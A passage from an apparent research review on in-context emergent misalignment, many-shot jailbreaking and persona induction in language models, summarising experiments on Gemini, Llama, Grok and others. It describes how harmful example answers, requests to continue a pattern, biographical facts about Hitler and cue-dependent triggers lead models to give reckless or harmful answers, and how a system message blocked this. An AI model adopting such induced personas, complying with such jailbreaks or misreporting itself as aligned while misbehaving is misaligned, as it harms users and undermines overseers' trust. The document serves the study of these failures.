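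Kim and colleagues also ran harmful examples under an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot. The examples had little effect until the prompt was nearly full. Llama 3.1 70B answered 4% of the questions with 256 examples and 78% with 512. Over the same increase, Qwen2.5-7B went from 10% to 92% and Qwen2.5-14B from zero to 22%, while the other three main models stayed below 5%. Such a late, sudden jump looks like an effect of length, but they did not test harmless or filler text under the ordinary instruction, so it is unclear whether 128,000 tokens of any text would have done the same.

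The choice of questions also matters. Models refused their 50 requests under the ordinary instruction, and each request accounts for two percentage points of the result. Dai and Patel used 1,404 questions, many of which their models would answer without any examples.

The two papers disagree most directly about Llama 3.1 8B, which both tested. Kim and colleagues found that harmless examples raised its compliance from 2% to a peak of 22% at eight examples, but the effect had vanished by 128. Dai and Patel, who used no override instruction, found that harmless examples lowered its compliance even though they made the prompt longer. Dai and Patel's prompts were shorter than Kim and colleagues', at most roughly 64,000 tokens for 128 examples, and may not have reached the lengths at which refusals fail.

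If long prompts weaken refusals by themselves, adding examples increases compliance partly by making the prompt longer, regardless of what the examples contain. The fixed-total experiment is a reasonable control for this because prompts with the same total number of examples are of similar length. Dai and Patel also deliberately matched example lengths when they used the safe rewrites. Compliance in Llama, OLMo and Gemma still depended on how many of the examples were harmful, so length alone does not explain the effect in those models.

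## Whether harmful examples change answers to harmless questions

Harmless questions can show whether a model has turned malicious, which experiments that end with a harmful request cannot do. Anil and colleagues included harmless questions in their insult tests, but took them from the same set as the examples, so the insults showed only that the models had picked up the demonstrated behaviour.

In August 2026 Liu and colleagues ran a fuller test for in-context emergent misalignment. They put a few pieces of bad advice on one subject into the prompt, then asked the model about a different subject.

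### Eight pieces of bad advice

Each prompt contained eight reckless answers, all about money or all about extreme sports, followed by one of 64 test questions. The answers came from public datasets that other researchers had built to cause emergent misalignment through training, and the questions came from earlier studies of the same effect. The main model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Some of the 64 questions concern quick money, physical danger or medical safety, which are too close to the examples to count as unrelated. The team therefore chose a strict set of 35 questions from their wording alone, without looking at results. This set excludes anything close to finance, physical risk, medicine, crime or a vulnerable person seeking help, and keeps questions on wishes, philosophy and creative writing.

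The team drew ten separate sets of eight answers for each subject and wrote two prompts for each set. One prompt showed the answers as an assistant's replies, each below the question it answered, and ended where the next reply would go. The other showed the same answers, word for word, as excerpts from reference documents and left out the users' questions.

Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, then scored each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, which excluded gibberish. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses.

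| Subject of the examples | Test questions | Shown as the assistant's replies | Shown as documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | All 64 | 30.6 | 0.6 |
| Finance | Strict 35 | 28.6 | 1.1 |
| Extreme sports | All 64 | 32.3 | 0.8 |
| Extreme sports | Strict 35 | 31.4 | 1.4 |

On the full set, the gaps are 30.0 points for finance (confidence interval about 20 to 41) and 31.6 points for sports (about 22 to 42). Both subjects had a gap in all ten draws, but the finance gap ranged from 11 to 41 points, so its size depends a good deal on which eight answers the prompt contains.

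These figures give a rate of about 33% for both subjects on the 29 questions that the strict set leaves out, against 29% and 31% on the strict questions. Gemini therefore gave bad answers to unrelated questions nearly as often as to related ones. If the model had learned a narrow mapping, giving reckless advice only about money, we would expect a much lower rate on the unrelated questions.

The effect was still uneven. In each subject, the examples made answers worse on only 21 or 22 of the 35 strict questions.

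One of the published pairs of answers concerns a person who feels isolated after moving abroad. With the examples in the prompt, the model recommended cutting off friends and family at home to force a faster adjustment. With the same text presented as excerpts, it expressed sympathy and suggested learning the language gradually. The team chose this pair by a fixed rule, not for how striking it was.

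Claude scored the responses, so two people also labelled 320 of them without knowing which prompt had produced each one. They agreed on 98%, and a third person settled the rest. These labels showed misalignment in 31.3% of the responses after finance examples and in none after finance documents. The rates were 26.3% after sports examples and 1.3% after sports documents. Claude missed about 15% of the responses that the people counted as misaligned and rarely flagged one they counted as sound, so the main rates are, if anything, slightly low.

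The gap also appeared on 35 new questions, which other researchers had written to draw out particular character traits. It was between 51 and 68 points in each of four layouts, from plain transcripts to structured data, so Gemini evidently responds to something other than the layout of the examples.

### Examples to continue and text to consult

A worked example differs from a quoted document in several ways. To separate these differences, the team presented the same eight financial answers in different forms and collected 128 responses to each.

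| Presentation of the same eight answers | Misaligned responses (%) |
|---|---|
| Worked examples, ending where the next reply belongs | 37.5 |
| Documents | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8 |
| Log of an assistant's past responses | 3.9 |
| The same log, with a request to continue in its style | 52.3 |
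| Documents, with a request to continue in their style | 68.0 |

Gemini's behaviour depends mainly on whether the prompt invites it to continue the conduct in the harmful examples. Examples in a question-and-answer layout have no effect if the answers are labelled as mistakes or somebody else's cases, while examples in documents have a very large effect once the user asks for more of the same.

Asking the model to continue produced no misaligned answers when the team replaced the harmful documents with sensible ones on the same subject. With harmful documents and the same request, 54.3% of answers to the strict questions were misaligned, for both finance and sports. Each sensible document was within two words of the length of its harmful counterpart. Matching length is worthwhile because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in response length largely explain one apparent finding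 about emergent misalignment in training, that models recover almost instantly after a few good examples.

A written description of a misaligned persona, with no examples, produced misaligned answers more often than the harmful examples did. The rates were 68.8% with the description and 41.4% with the examples in the finance version, and 42.2% and 23.4% in the sports version. Descriptions of a safe persona produced no misaligned answers. These results fit the idea that harmful examples work by suggesting a character, since describing that character directly should then have at least as much effect. But a description of a character is also an instruction to behave like it, so it could have this effect even if the examples work some other way.

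### Ordinary instruction following

Liu and colleagues concede that plain instruction following could produce this pattern, with Gemini giving reckless or sensible answers depending on which the user asks for. The 68% figure would then measure how often Gemini agrees to such a request, and the answers would still come from the ordinary Assistant, writing in the requested style.

The plain examples are a harder case because they contain no request. However, a list of worked examples that stops just before the next answer is a common way to ask for another of the same kind. If Gemini reads the list that way, it has been asked for a harmful answer. Marks and colleagues explain the effect of inoculation prompting similarly, because they take bad behavior on request to be weak evidence about the character of whoever complies.

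The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment that placed the harmful answers in the model's own earlier turns, as if it had already given them to the user. In the main test, the examples were text inside a single message. Without a request to continue, Gemini gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time after harmful financial advice and 1.0% after harmful sports advice. On the same 35 questions, it had given misaligned answers 53% to 68% of the time when the examples were written into one message.

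The persona reading has trouble explaining this result. A model's own past replies should be the strongest evidence about its character, yet they had almost no effect, while a typed-out list of examples had a large one. A defender could answer that the default Assistant persona is strongest in a genuine chat, the setting post-training shaped, and weakest in a block of text that could have come from anywhere. That may be right, but it requires an assumption that the instruction-following account doesn't need.

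Instruction following doesn't explain why the model would interpret the instruction so broadly. The examples were all about money, so a model that took them as a request for reckless financial advice would have answered the question about loneliness normally. About three times in ten, Gemini behaved as though the request covered everything. Even if the whole effect is obedience, the model inferred something much broader than the examples showed. It could have inferred a general rule, such as "give reckless answers", or a reckless character to play. The results don't distinguish between the two, and an attempt to control the effect by steering a model's internal activations failed.

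Examples containing common misconceptions also produced misaligned answers to the test questions, with a gap of 16.4 points over documents. This result fits a rule a little better than a malicious character, because repeating a popular myth is poor evidence of malice. A rule such as "give wrong answers" would explain it, but so would an ignorant character, particularly if the judge gives false answers lower alignment scores.

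### Who appears to be speaking

In a second arm of the experiment with conversation histories, the harmful text came back as the output of a tool, a program the model had called, such as a search. Once the user asked Gemini to continue the pattern, it gave misaligned answers 45% to 52% of the time, whichever role the text had.

Grok 4.1, from xAI, behaved differently. It followed the pattern in its own earlier replies at rates of 35.2% for finance and 19.0% for sports, but at only 1.0% and 1.9% when the same request came in text from a tool. The experiment used only three sets of examples, and the difference between roles was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

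Grok's pattern seems to fit the persona reading better, because under that reading the speaker's identity should matter. But it could equally come from training against prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in web pages or files that a model retrieves. To prevent this, developers train models to distrust instructions in tool output, and a model trained this way would ignore the request for reasons unrelated to its persona.

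A third arrangement, closer to everyday use, had a search system retrieve eight documents for each question from a collection with equal numbers of harmful and sound ones. Harmful documents made up 26% of those retrieved for finance and 46% for sports. When the prompt asked Gemini to follow the documents' behaviour, it gave unsafe answers to 18.8% of on-topic finance questions and 54.5% of on-topic sports questions. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, the rates were 1.0% and 2.6%. On the 64 broad questions, the finance version produced seven coherent misaligned answers in 256, which is not significantly different from none. In that case the model learned the demonstrated behaviour, but the behaviour did not spread much to broader questions, perhaps because sound documents were retrieved alongside the harmful ones.

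### More examples, weaker effect

Many-shot jailbreaking gets stronger with more examples, but in-context emergent misalignment got weaker in the one test that varied the number of examples. The table shows the percentage of coherent responses that were misaligned.

| Examples in the prompt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless financial advice | 40.6 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 27.4 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
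| False beliefs | 3.3 | 16.1 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 12.7 |

Two pieces of bad financial advice had as much effect as eight, but 64 had about a fifth as much. Gemini refused more often as the prompt got longer. It took at least four false-belief examples to have an effect, which then stayed roughly level as more were added.

This result comes from a single set of examples, so the decline could reflect which examples the longer prompts added rather than how many. If the decline holds up, none of the growth formulas from earlier sections can describe it, because in all of them more examples always make the demonstrated behaviour more likely.

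The Bayesian approach can still account for a decline if the model also considers the hypothesis that somebody built the prompt to manipulate it. In an example with invented numbers, the ordinary Assistant gives bad advice one time in ten, a reckless adviser gives it five times in six, and a manipulative prompt contains only bad advice. The starting probabilities are 89.9% for the Assistant, 10% for the adviser and 0.1% for manipulation. The adviser's probability rises to 87% after two bad answers and 96% after eight. It then falls to 23% after 32 and almost zero after 64, because an unbroken run of bad advice is more likely under manipulation than from an adviser who sometimes gives good advice.

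On this account, in-context misalignment and many-shot compliance could follow the same rule, with the models differing in how readily they treat a prompt as a trap. Claude 2.0 in 2023 may have had little training against long harmful prompts, and a 2026 model probably had more.

### A system message that removed the effect

The team then tried to block the effect with a system message that told Gemini to treat the supplied text as untrusted evidence. They tested it on one kind of attack that asked the model directly to continue the harmful pattern and another that claimed false authority for the same request. Without the system message, between 40.0% and 56.2% of responses were misaligned, but with it, none of the responses in four sets of 105 were. The user's message was the same with and without the system message. In a separate check, the model could still find information that appeared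 only in the untrusted text.

Liu and colleagues did not test the system message against plain examples that contain no request, and they do not present it as a general defence, since a determined attacker could adapt. The result somewhat favours the view that the model was following instructions. A higher-ranking instruction completely cancelled a lower-ranking one, as it should in a model trained to rank its instructions, whereas a persona brought out by the examples might have left some trace. But a system message also states what sort of assistant is answering, so it could instead have restored the default character.

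System messages did much worse in a different setting. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had several models play conversational games that set personal gain against the common good. The models became more anti-social after playing, and more so when the researchers had steered the other players to act maliciously. Reinforcing a model's system prompt was not enough to prevent this shift and often made it worse.

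This result complicates the finding that harmful text has no effect unless the prompt presents it as conduct to continue, because the models shifted partly in response to other players' malicious moves. But a player in a game has reasons to answer hostility with hostility, so the shift is as much a sensible strategy as a change of character.

### Models that did not change

The Gemini results above do not hold for language models in general. The table shows the share of misaligned responses from the other large commercial models when the prompt contains eight examples.

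| Model | Examples | As the assistant's replies (%) | As documents (%) | Responses per figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 10.9 | 0.0 | 128 |
| Grok 4.1 | False beliefs | 12.5 | 0.0 | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Finance | 1.6 | 0.8 | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | False beliefs | 6.2 | 0.0 | 128 |
| GPT-5.5 | Both | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Both | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 | Both | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32 |

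The three zeros at the bottom come from a quick screen with 16 questions. They rule out an effect as large as Gemini's, but not a small one. A model that gave misaligned answers 5% of the time would still have about a 20% chance of giving none in 32 attempts.

The team tested these open models with up to 128 examples: Qwen2.5 in four sizes from 7 to 72 billion parameters, Qwen3-32B and two Mistral models. Most refused or became incoherent, and the rates of misaligned answers stayed below 3%. The exception was Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched off, which gave misaligned answers 9.6% of the time after 128 sports examples and 7.7% of the time after documents, so the format made little difference for that model.

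These null results do not favour the task reading either. To support it, a model would have to adopt the demonstrated behaviour on the subject of the examples and answer other questions as before. Models that refuse to follow the examples have learned neither a task nor a persona from them.

### The same advice in training

Open models that are unaffected by bad advice in a prompt change their answers to harmless questions when fine-tuned on it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which introduced the datasets used here, reports this effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including one with only half a billion parameters.

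The fine-tuning account predicts that a prompted model and a trained one should behave alike on unrelated questions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, made nearly that comparison with Qwen3.5-9B. One copy of the model received a prompt containing 100 exchanges of bad medical advice, written as its own earlier replies. Kaplan fine-tuned another copy on 6,000 examples from the same dataset. Both then answered 180 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would accept more access or resources than its job requires.

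| Condition | Change in aligned answers on self-interest (points) | Harmful answers to new medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad exchanges in the prompt, reasoning on | +0.9 | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice, reasoning on | −12.1 | 7% |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice, reasoning off | −42.9 | 54% |

Kaplan compared each model with a version that had received correct advice in the same way. For the prompted model, the result is precise enough to rule out any shift larger than 2.5 points.

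The comparison is less damaging to the fine-tuning account than it appears. The prompt contained only a hundred examples, while the training run went through 6,000 examples twice. More importantly, the prompted model was always allowed to reason before answering, and reasoning can hide misalignment in this model. A copy trained on a mixture that was three-quarters bad advice looked normal with reasoning on but was 30 points less aligned with reasoning off. Nobody has yet run the prompted version with reasoning off. Bad medical advice was also a weak trigger in Gemini's prompts (4.7%, against 40.0% for finance), although Kaplan cites earlier work that ranks it among the most damaging subjects to train on. This mismatch suggests that prompts and training work somewhat differently.

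The bad examples did affect the prompted model. It left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered because it reasoned until it ran out of space, which never happened after correct examples. On 75% of questions, its reasoning mentioned being tested, compared with 39% after correct examples and at most 15% with no examples. These percentages rely on a word list that Kaplan chose after seeing the data. Still, a model that mentions being tested this often is probably suspicious of the prompt, which fits the invented manipulation hypothesis.

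A similar difference between examples and documents appears in training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning on harmful documents written by people did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. No user asks for anything during training, so obedience to a request cannot explain that gap. In both experiments, harmful text affected other answers when it showed an assistant answering somebody. Both the task reading and the persona reading predict this gap and the one in prompts.

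There is also a reason to expect the effects of training on narrow advice to spread. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a generally misaligned solution fits the training data better than a narrow one and holds up better under small disturbances. Models can learn the narrow solution, but only when training includes an added penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved. It is unknown whether prompting also favors general solutions, though Gemini's results are consistent with that.

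### Spread to philosophy, but not to deception

After eight examples about money, Gemini gave reckless answers to questions about philosophy. In the topic-mismatch experiment, roughly two hundred examples on discrimination did not make Claude 2.0 answer questions about deception. Taken at face value, these results suggest that a narrow set of examples affects answers to distant harmless questions more than answers to closely related harmful ones.

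Refusal training may explain part of the difference. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with deception, so an inferred rule or character has to overcome that training before it affects the answer. They don't train models to refuse questions about loneliness, so even a modest shift shows in the answer.

Another difference is that users asked for the harm in the discrimination prompts but not in the financial ones. If the persona reading is right, unrequested harm should spread further. The simplest explanation, however, is that the two models are three years apart and come from different companies.

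Testing a single model on harmful requests after the financial examples and on harmless questions after the discrimination examples would separate these possibilities. Liu and colleagues ran neither test, so their data provide little evidence about whether the standard jailbreak, which shows an obliging assistant, makes a model malicious.

A model can take on a malicious character without becoming compliant. In the 2025 talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans, one of the researchers who discovered the effect, described models that voiced harmful views after learning from insecure code but still refused harmful requests.

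*The Assistant Axis* gives evidence in the other direction. Models played one of 275 roles while answering an innocuous question, then received an unrelated harmful request in the next turn. The further the first answer had moved the model's internal state from the default Assistant, the more often the second answer was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so this distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Taking on a character therefore weakens refusals to some extent, and the effect depends on the character.

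### One kind of misalignment or several

All of the rates for Gemini come from a single alignment score. A reckless adviser, a habitual liar and a character who hates people could all score below 30 out of 100, so the rates can't show whether the low-scoring answers come from one persona. This matters because the persona reading differs most from the task reading when it predicts traits that the examples never showed.

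In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They then measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and hostility to humans. They excluded test items on the same subject as the training data and expressed each change as a share of how much worse the model could have become.

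The usual misalignment rate, based on eight standard questions, correlated strongly (0.84) with how much a model had changed overall, but it was a poor guide to the ways in which the model had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Most of the large differences between models with the same rate were in deception. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code left the standard rate at zero but raised discrimination by 0.18. Each combination had only one training run, so some of these differences may be chance. The comparison still shows that two models can be equally misaligned by the usual measure and behave quite differently, which may mean they have different characters.

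Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a similar split in how models describe themselves. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of narrow bad data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and reported being misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. A single coherent villainous persona should not produce both. These results also make asking a prompted model to describe itself an unreliable way to tell an Assistant playing along from one that has changed, because a model can call itself aligned after training that involved no request to play a part.

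*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports contrary evidence that four unrelated kinds of bad training data act through one shared internal pattern, which the model already had before fine-tuning. The two findings may be compatible, because different data could push a model in a common direction and still leave it with a different mixture of faults. The paper also finds that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increases broad misalignment, which resembles the advantage of varied examples in the topic-mismatch experiment. The matching experiment for prompts would mix bad advice on money, sports and medicine in a single set of eight examples and compare the spread with that from one subject.

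A fine-tuned model can also have a bad character that appears only in response to certain cues. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a question mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, on topics well beyond cooking. In another version, 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat. Fewer than 0.4% of answers to the usual questions were misaligned, compared with 25.0% when the system prompt asked for answers formatted like code.

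In-context misalignment may be closer to this conditional sort than to the general one. Gemini's test question came directly after the bad examples and in the same layout, so the cue was always present. The results for documents and for real conversation turns could then mean that Gemini treats the examples as a setting where different conduct applies, and returns to its usual conduct as soon as the setting changes. Some people also behave this way, and it is not obvious whether to call it a character or a rule.

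## Whether harmless facts about a character can make a model adopt it

In nearly every experiment so far, the prompt contained the kind of behaviour that the researchers then looked for in the answers, so the model could have been following a rule or playing a character. Harmless facts about a character make it easier to tell which, because a prompt that describes someone's taste in music and daily routine contains no harmful answer to copy. If the model then expresses that person's cruelty when asked an unrelated question, the cruelty must come from what the model learned about the person in pre-training.

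A positive result shows that a prompt can bring out a persona. It doesn't show that the harmful demonstrations in a jailbreak do so.

### Facts about Hitler

In February 2026, Berczi, Kim, Ududec and Requeima described a test of this in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They wrote first-person questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, on subjects such as his birthplace, favourite music and daily habits. No single fact identified him, and none was political.

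They put different numbers of these facts before two kinds of question. Five questions asked for personal details, such as the speaker's name and year of birth, to check whether the model answered as Hitler. Another five came from research on emergent misalignment and asked, for example, what the model would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times for every number of facts, each time in a new conversation, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

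Llama 3.3 70B answered as Hitler half the time after about six facts and almost always after 15. The rate followed an S-shaped curve, which the belief-dynamics equation fit well. GPT-4.1 followed a similar curve but levelled off at around 90%.

Alignment fell as identification with Hitler rose. With 32 facts, Llama scored 20 to 30 out of 100 for alignment and GPT-4.1 scored 70 to 80. The team's summary gives a smaller fall for Llama, from about 92 to 53, without stating the number of facts, so the exact size of the effect is unclear. The effect also depends on the questions, since Llama fell only from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38 that included daily life and science. The original five questions ask for opinions on power, history and the sexes, where Hitler would be most likely to sound different from an assistant.

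The alignment questions are a stronger test of the persona interpretation than the biographical ones. A model that has read several answers about someone's childhood and is then asked for his mother's name is still doing the same task, but nothing in the prompt resembles a question about ruling the world.

Each of the six facts rules out most candidates. If one person in ten fits each fact and the facts are independent, only one in a million fits all six. Hitler also appears in pre-training text far more often than almost anyone else who would fit.

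In a follow-up paper, Kim, Berczi and Ududec tested nine personas on thirteen models, which identified as the persona more than 50% of the time within 3 to 10 facts. Models given facts about harmful figures voiced those figures' characteristic views on unrelated questions at rates of up to 80%, while the harmless personas produced almost no misalignment. If the long, unusual prompts had simply weakened safety training, the effect should have been much the same whoever they described. Content filters flagged 3% of the prompts, compared with 24% to 33% of direct instructions to play the same character, so the facts seem harmless individually.

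The facts in that paper appeared as ordinary conversational turns. Liu and colleagues found that bad advice in Gemini's own earlier turns had almost no effect unless the user asked for more of it. The two papers tested different models, but developers also have much more reason to train a model not to continue harmful advice than to train it not to continue a biography.

### Characters tied to a tag

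Another version of the Hitler experiment mixed the facts with an equal number of ordinary AI answers, such as a statement that an AI has no birthplace, and put a formatting tag around the Hitler facts only. Llama answered as Hitler almost every time when the final question had the tag, but stayed closer to the usual assistant when it didn't. Moving the tag to the AI answers reversed the pattern.

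They interpret this as the model keeping separate beliefs about who is speaking in each setting. The model could instead have learned a conditional rule ("answer as this man when the tag is present"), so the result supports the task reading about as well as the persona reading.

Fine-tuned personas showed the same separation. A copy of GPT-4.1 trained to answer as Hitler only when the tag appeared did so 60% of the time with the tag. Adding AI answers to the prompt as contrary evidence lowered that rate to zero if those answers carried the tag and raised it to 72% if they didn't.

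Contrary evidence also worked on a copy trained without tags, but less well after longer training. AI answers in the prompt recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the data, but only 14% after five. This fits the Bayesian account, in which training changes the prior and the prompt supplies evidence. However, the first four or eight AI answers made the lightly trained copies more likely to answer as Hitler. The team suspects that the question-and-answer layout, which resembled the training data, cued the trained behavior before the content of the answers had any effect.

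### Examples that failed to produce a character

The method also worked for some other figures. One set of examples was based on the *Terminator* films, in which the machine is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. GPT-4.1 gave evil responses about 44% of the time after a single example set in 1984, and the rate levelled off at 70% to 79% with more examples. Llama reached only about 30% with 32 examples, although it had adopted the Hitler persona more readily than GPT-4.1. Examples about three American presidents led to president-like answers 40% to 60% of the time.

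Three other datasets, on German cities, Israeli dishes and outdated bird names, produced essentially no change with up to 90 examples. The team infers that a character must already be coherent and well represented in pre-training data for a model to adopt it.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) provides better evidence for that inference, using the same method on 15 historical characters. With 32 facts, Llama 3.3 70B took on the right identity 50% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 80% to 100% for the more famous characters to zero for the obscure ones.

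Poor representation can't fully explain the bird-name result, though. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names, and it then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance by citing the telegraph as a major recent invention. Unless the models differ a lot, the prompted model also had a 19th-century persona that the prompt could have brought out.

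A simpler explanation is that a model shown a list of old bird names can easily infer the narrow task of giving old names, whereas a model shown facts about one man's life has to work out who he is to answer the next question about him. If so, models adopt a character from a prompt mainly when that is the easiest way to continue the pattern.

### Whether a compliant assistant is such a character

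Much of this work is based on the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out under that name in February 2026. They credit the idea to several writers going back to 2022. Formally, the characters a model learns in pre-training make up a probability distribution, which includes rival hypotheses about whether the Assistant is, for example, helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example is evidence that adds weight to the hypotheses that predicted the Assistant's response and takes weight from those that predicted something else. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation can shift it further.

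They apply this to many-shot jailbreaking, describing the demonstrations as "overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests." On this account, a jailbreak doesn't need a famous character, because the model still speaks as the Assistant but has changed its estimate of one of the Assistant's traits. The Hitler facts cause a larger change by replacing the Assistant with another character.

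Discrimination examples failed on questions about deception, which fits badly with the phrase "all requests." Marks and colleagues could reasonably reply that those answers were evidence about only one kind of request, but the theory would then no longer predict how far compliance will spread from a given set of examples.

If a jailbreak needs a ready-made character, it's unclear whether pre-training supplies one. Question-and-answer forums are full of people who answer whatever they are asked, and Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful behaviour a higher prior probability before post-training than after. Menacing machines are also common in fiction, and GPT-4.1 took on the Terminator's character after one example. But an obliging assistant without scruples has no name or life story, so it is more like the speaker who uses old bird names than like Hitler. Demonstrations of compliance also have an obvious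 narrow interpretation, which is that the model should answer the question.

The number of examples needed points the same way. Claude 2.0 needed dozens of demonstrations before it complied with any regularity, while Llama needed only about six facts to adopt the persona of Hitler. This is weak evidence, because the models differ and because refusal training directly discourages compliance but has little effect on how a model answers biographical questions. None of these studies tested whether giving a model harmless facts about a compliant assistant changes how often it refuses.

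### The role-play objection

One reader tried to replicate the Hitler experiment on Llama 3.3 70B and commented on the original post that the model seemed to recognise the setup. When a single message contained 15 facts and a question about gender roles, the model's output noted that the user seemed to be assembling someone's profile, or described in the third person what such a man would probably think. The reader suspected that the effect was role-play or implicit instruction-following rather than a change of persona.

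The team largely agreed. They had seen the same responses, and said that models realise the user wants a particular character and try to infer which one from the examples. They still count this as persona selection, though of a different type from that in fine-tuning, because many models also take on the character's typical behaviour. Their early results suggested that fine-tuned personas are deeper. They also noted some responses in which the model showed no awareness of imitating anyone.

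This concession weakens the test. Because the facts are harmless, the model can't have copied the harmful views from them, but it may still be obeying an implied request. Liu and colleagues faced the same problem with Gemini.

A model's answers about who it is are uncertain evidence of whether it has adopted a character. *The Assistant Axis* reports that Llama often takes on a human role immediately when told to, but seems to be aware that it is playing one when asked directly. One reply described Llama as a language model and "also an engineer." Steering its activations away from the Assistant made admissions of being a language model rarer.

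In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure more carefully how deeply a model adopts a persona. They used several methods to give three models each of four characters (Voldemort, Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie), and ran 30 tests on each combination. One set of tests measured how firmly the model claimed to be the character, including after it was asked to step out of the role. Another measured how much more harmful its behaviour became.

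Berczi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the character of Voldemort through examples, a system prompt or fine-tuning, and it introduced itself as Voldemort in all three cases. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from examples refused to help, while the fine-tuned and system-prompt versions gave advice. Across the study, the researchers classify personas built from examples as surface role-play, which a model readily drops when asked.

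Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed after reading the examples, and even a system prompt changed it much less than it changed the other models. On a scale from 0 to 1, persona depth was 0.35 for Claude and 0.96 for Llama. Claude rarely refused the identity questions outright and mostly kept answering as itself.

No combination in the study produced a large shift towards harm without a change of identity. A successful many-shot jailbreak might do so, if the model answered dangerous questions and still called itself an ordinary assistant. The study didn't include harmful demonstrations, and every method in it was meant to create a persona, so the lack of such cases may only reflect the choice of methods. Some of the fine-tuned models that Weckauff and colleagues studied would probably qualify, since they behaved harmfully but described themselves as aligned.

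Most of these scores are based on eight responses per test, and the wording of the questions affected the results considerably. Models with tag-dependent personas acknowledged playing a part 95% of the time when asked leading questions, but 45% of the time when asked open ones.

Even a model that plays a character well may not adopt it fully. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models play characters in 40 stories. At each of 3,846 decisions, it compared the character's choice with the same model's default choice, made without the persona. About three times in four, the default choice was one the character could have made. Where the two choices differed, the default was more cautious. This matches the Voldemort built from examples, who had the right name but still refused requests as the Assistant does.

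Whether the model is only playing a character matters less for a jailbreak, because dangerous instructions are just as usable when the model is acting. But it could affect how easily the behaviour stops and whether it spreads to questions where the role doesn't call for it.

### Playing a character and holding its beliefs

Sturgeon and colleagues looked for a difference between a model saying something in character and treating it as true. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and characters such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, who lived when people held beliefs now known to be false.

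The identity score came from five questions about matters such as name and birthplace. For worldview, a judge model read answers to five open-ended questions and rated from 0 to 100 how much they sounded like the character. A system prompt produced the right identity every time but a worldview score of only 59. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character produced scores of 98% for identity and 87 for worldview. The 32 biographical facts produced a worldview score of only 30.

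The third measure was a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. Its scores are scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The researchers also attributed a false claim to the model, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. In a separate test, they asked a follow-up question to see whether the model reasoned as though the claim were true.

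The table compares three kinds of fine-tuning in Llama. Open Character Training, a more thorough method, trains a model on a written description of a character and on the character's reflections about itself. The emergently misaligned model was trained on bad medical advice.

| Fine-tuning | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
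| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A model fine-tuned on Darwin's voice fluently asserted mistaken Victorian beliefs but usually gave them up afterward, often while still talking like Darwin. Prompted models and models given biographical facts stood by such claims even less often. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that these methods change what a model says but barely affect what it represents as true, while emergent misalignment changes both.

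With about 7,000 training examples each, Llama stood by 46% of its false claims after learning from bad advice and 3% after learning a character, so more training does not explain the difference.

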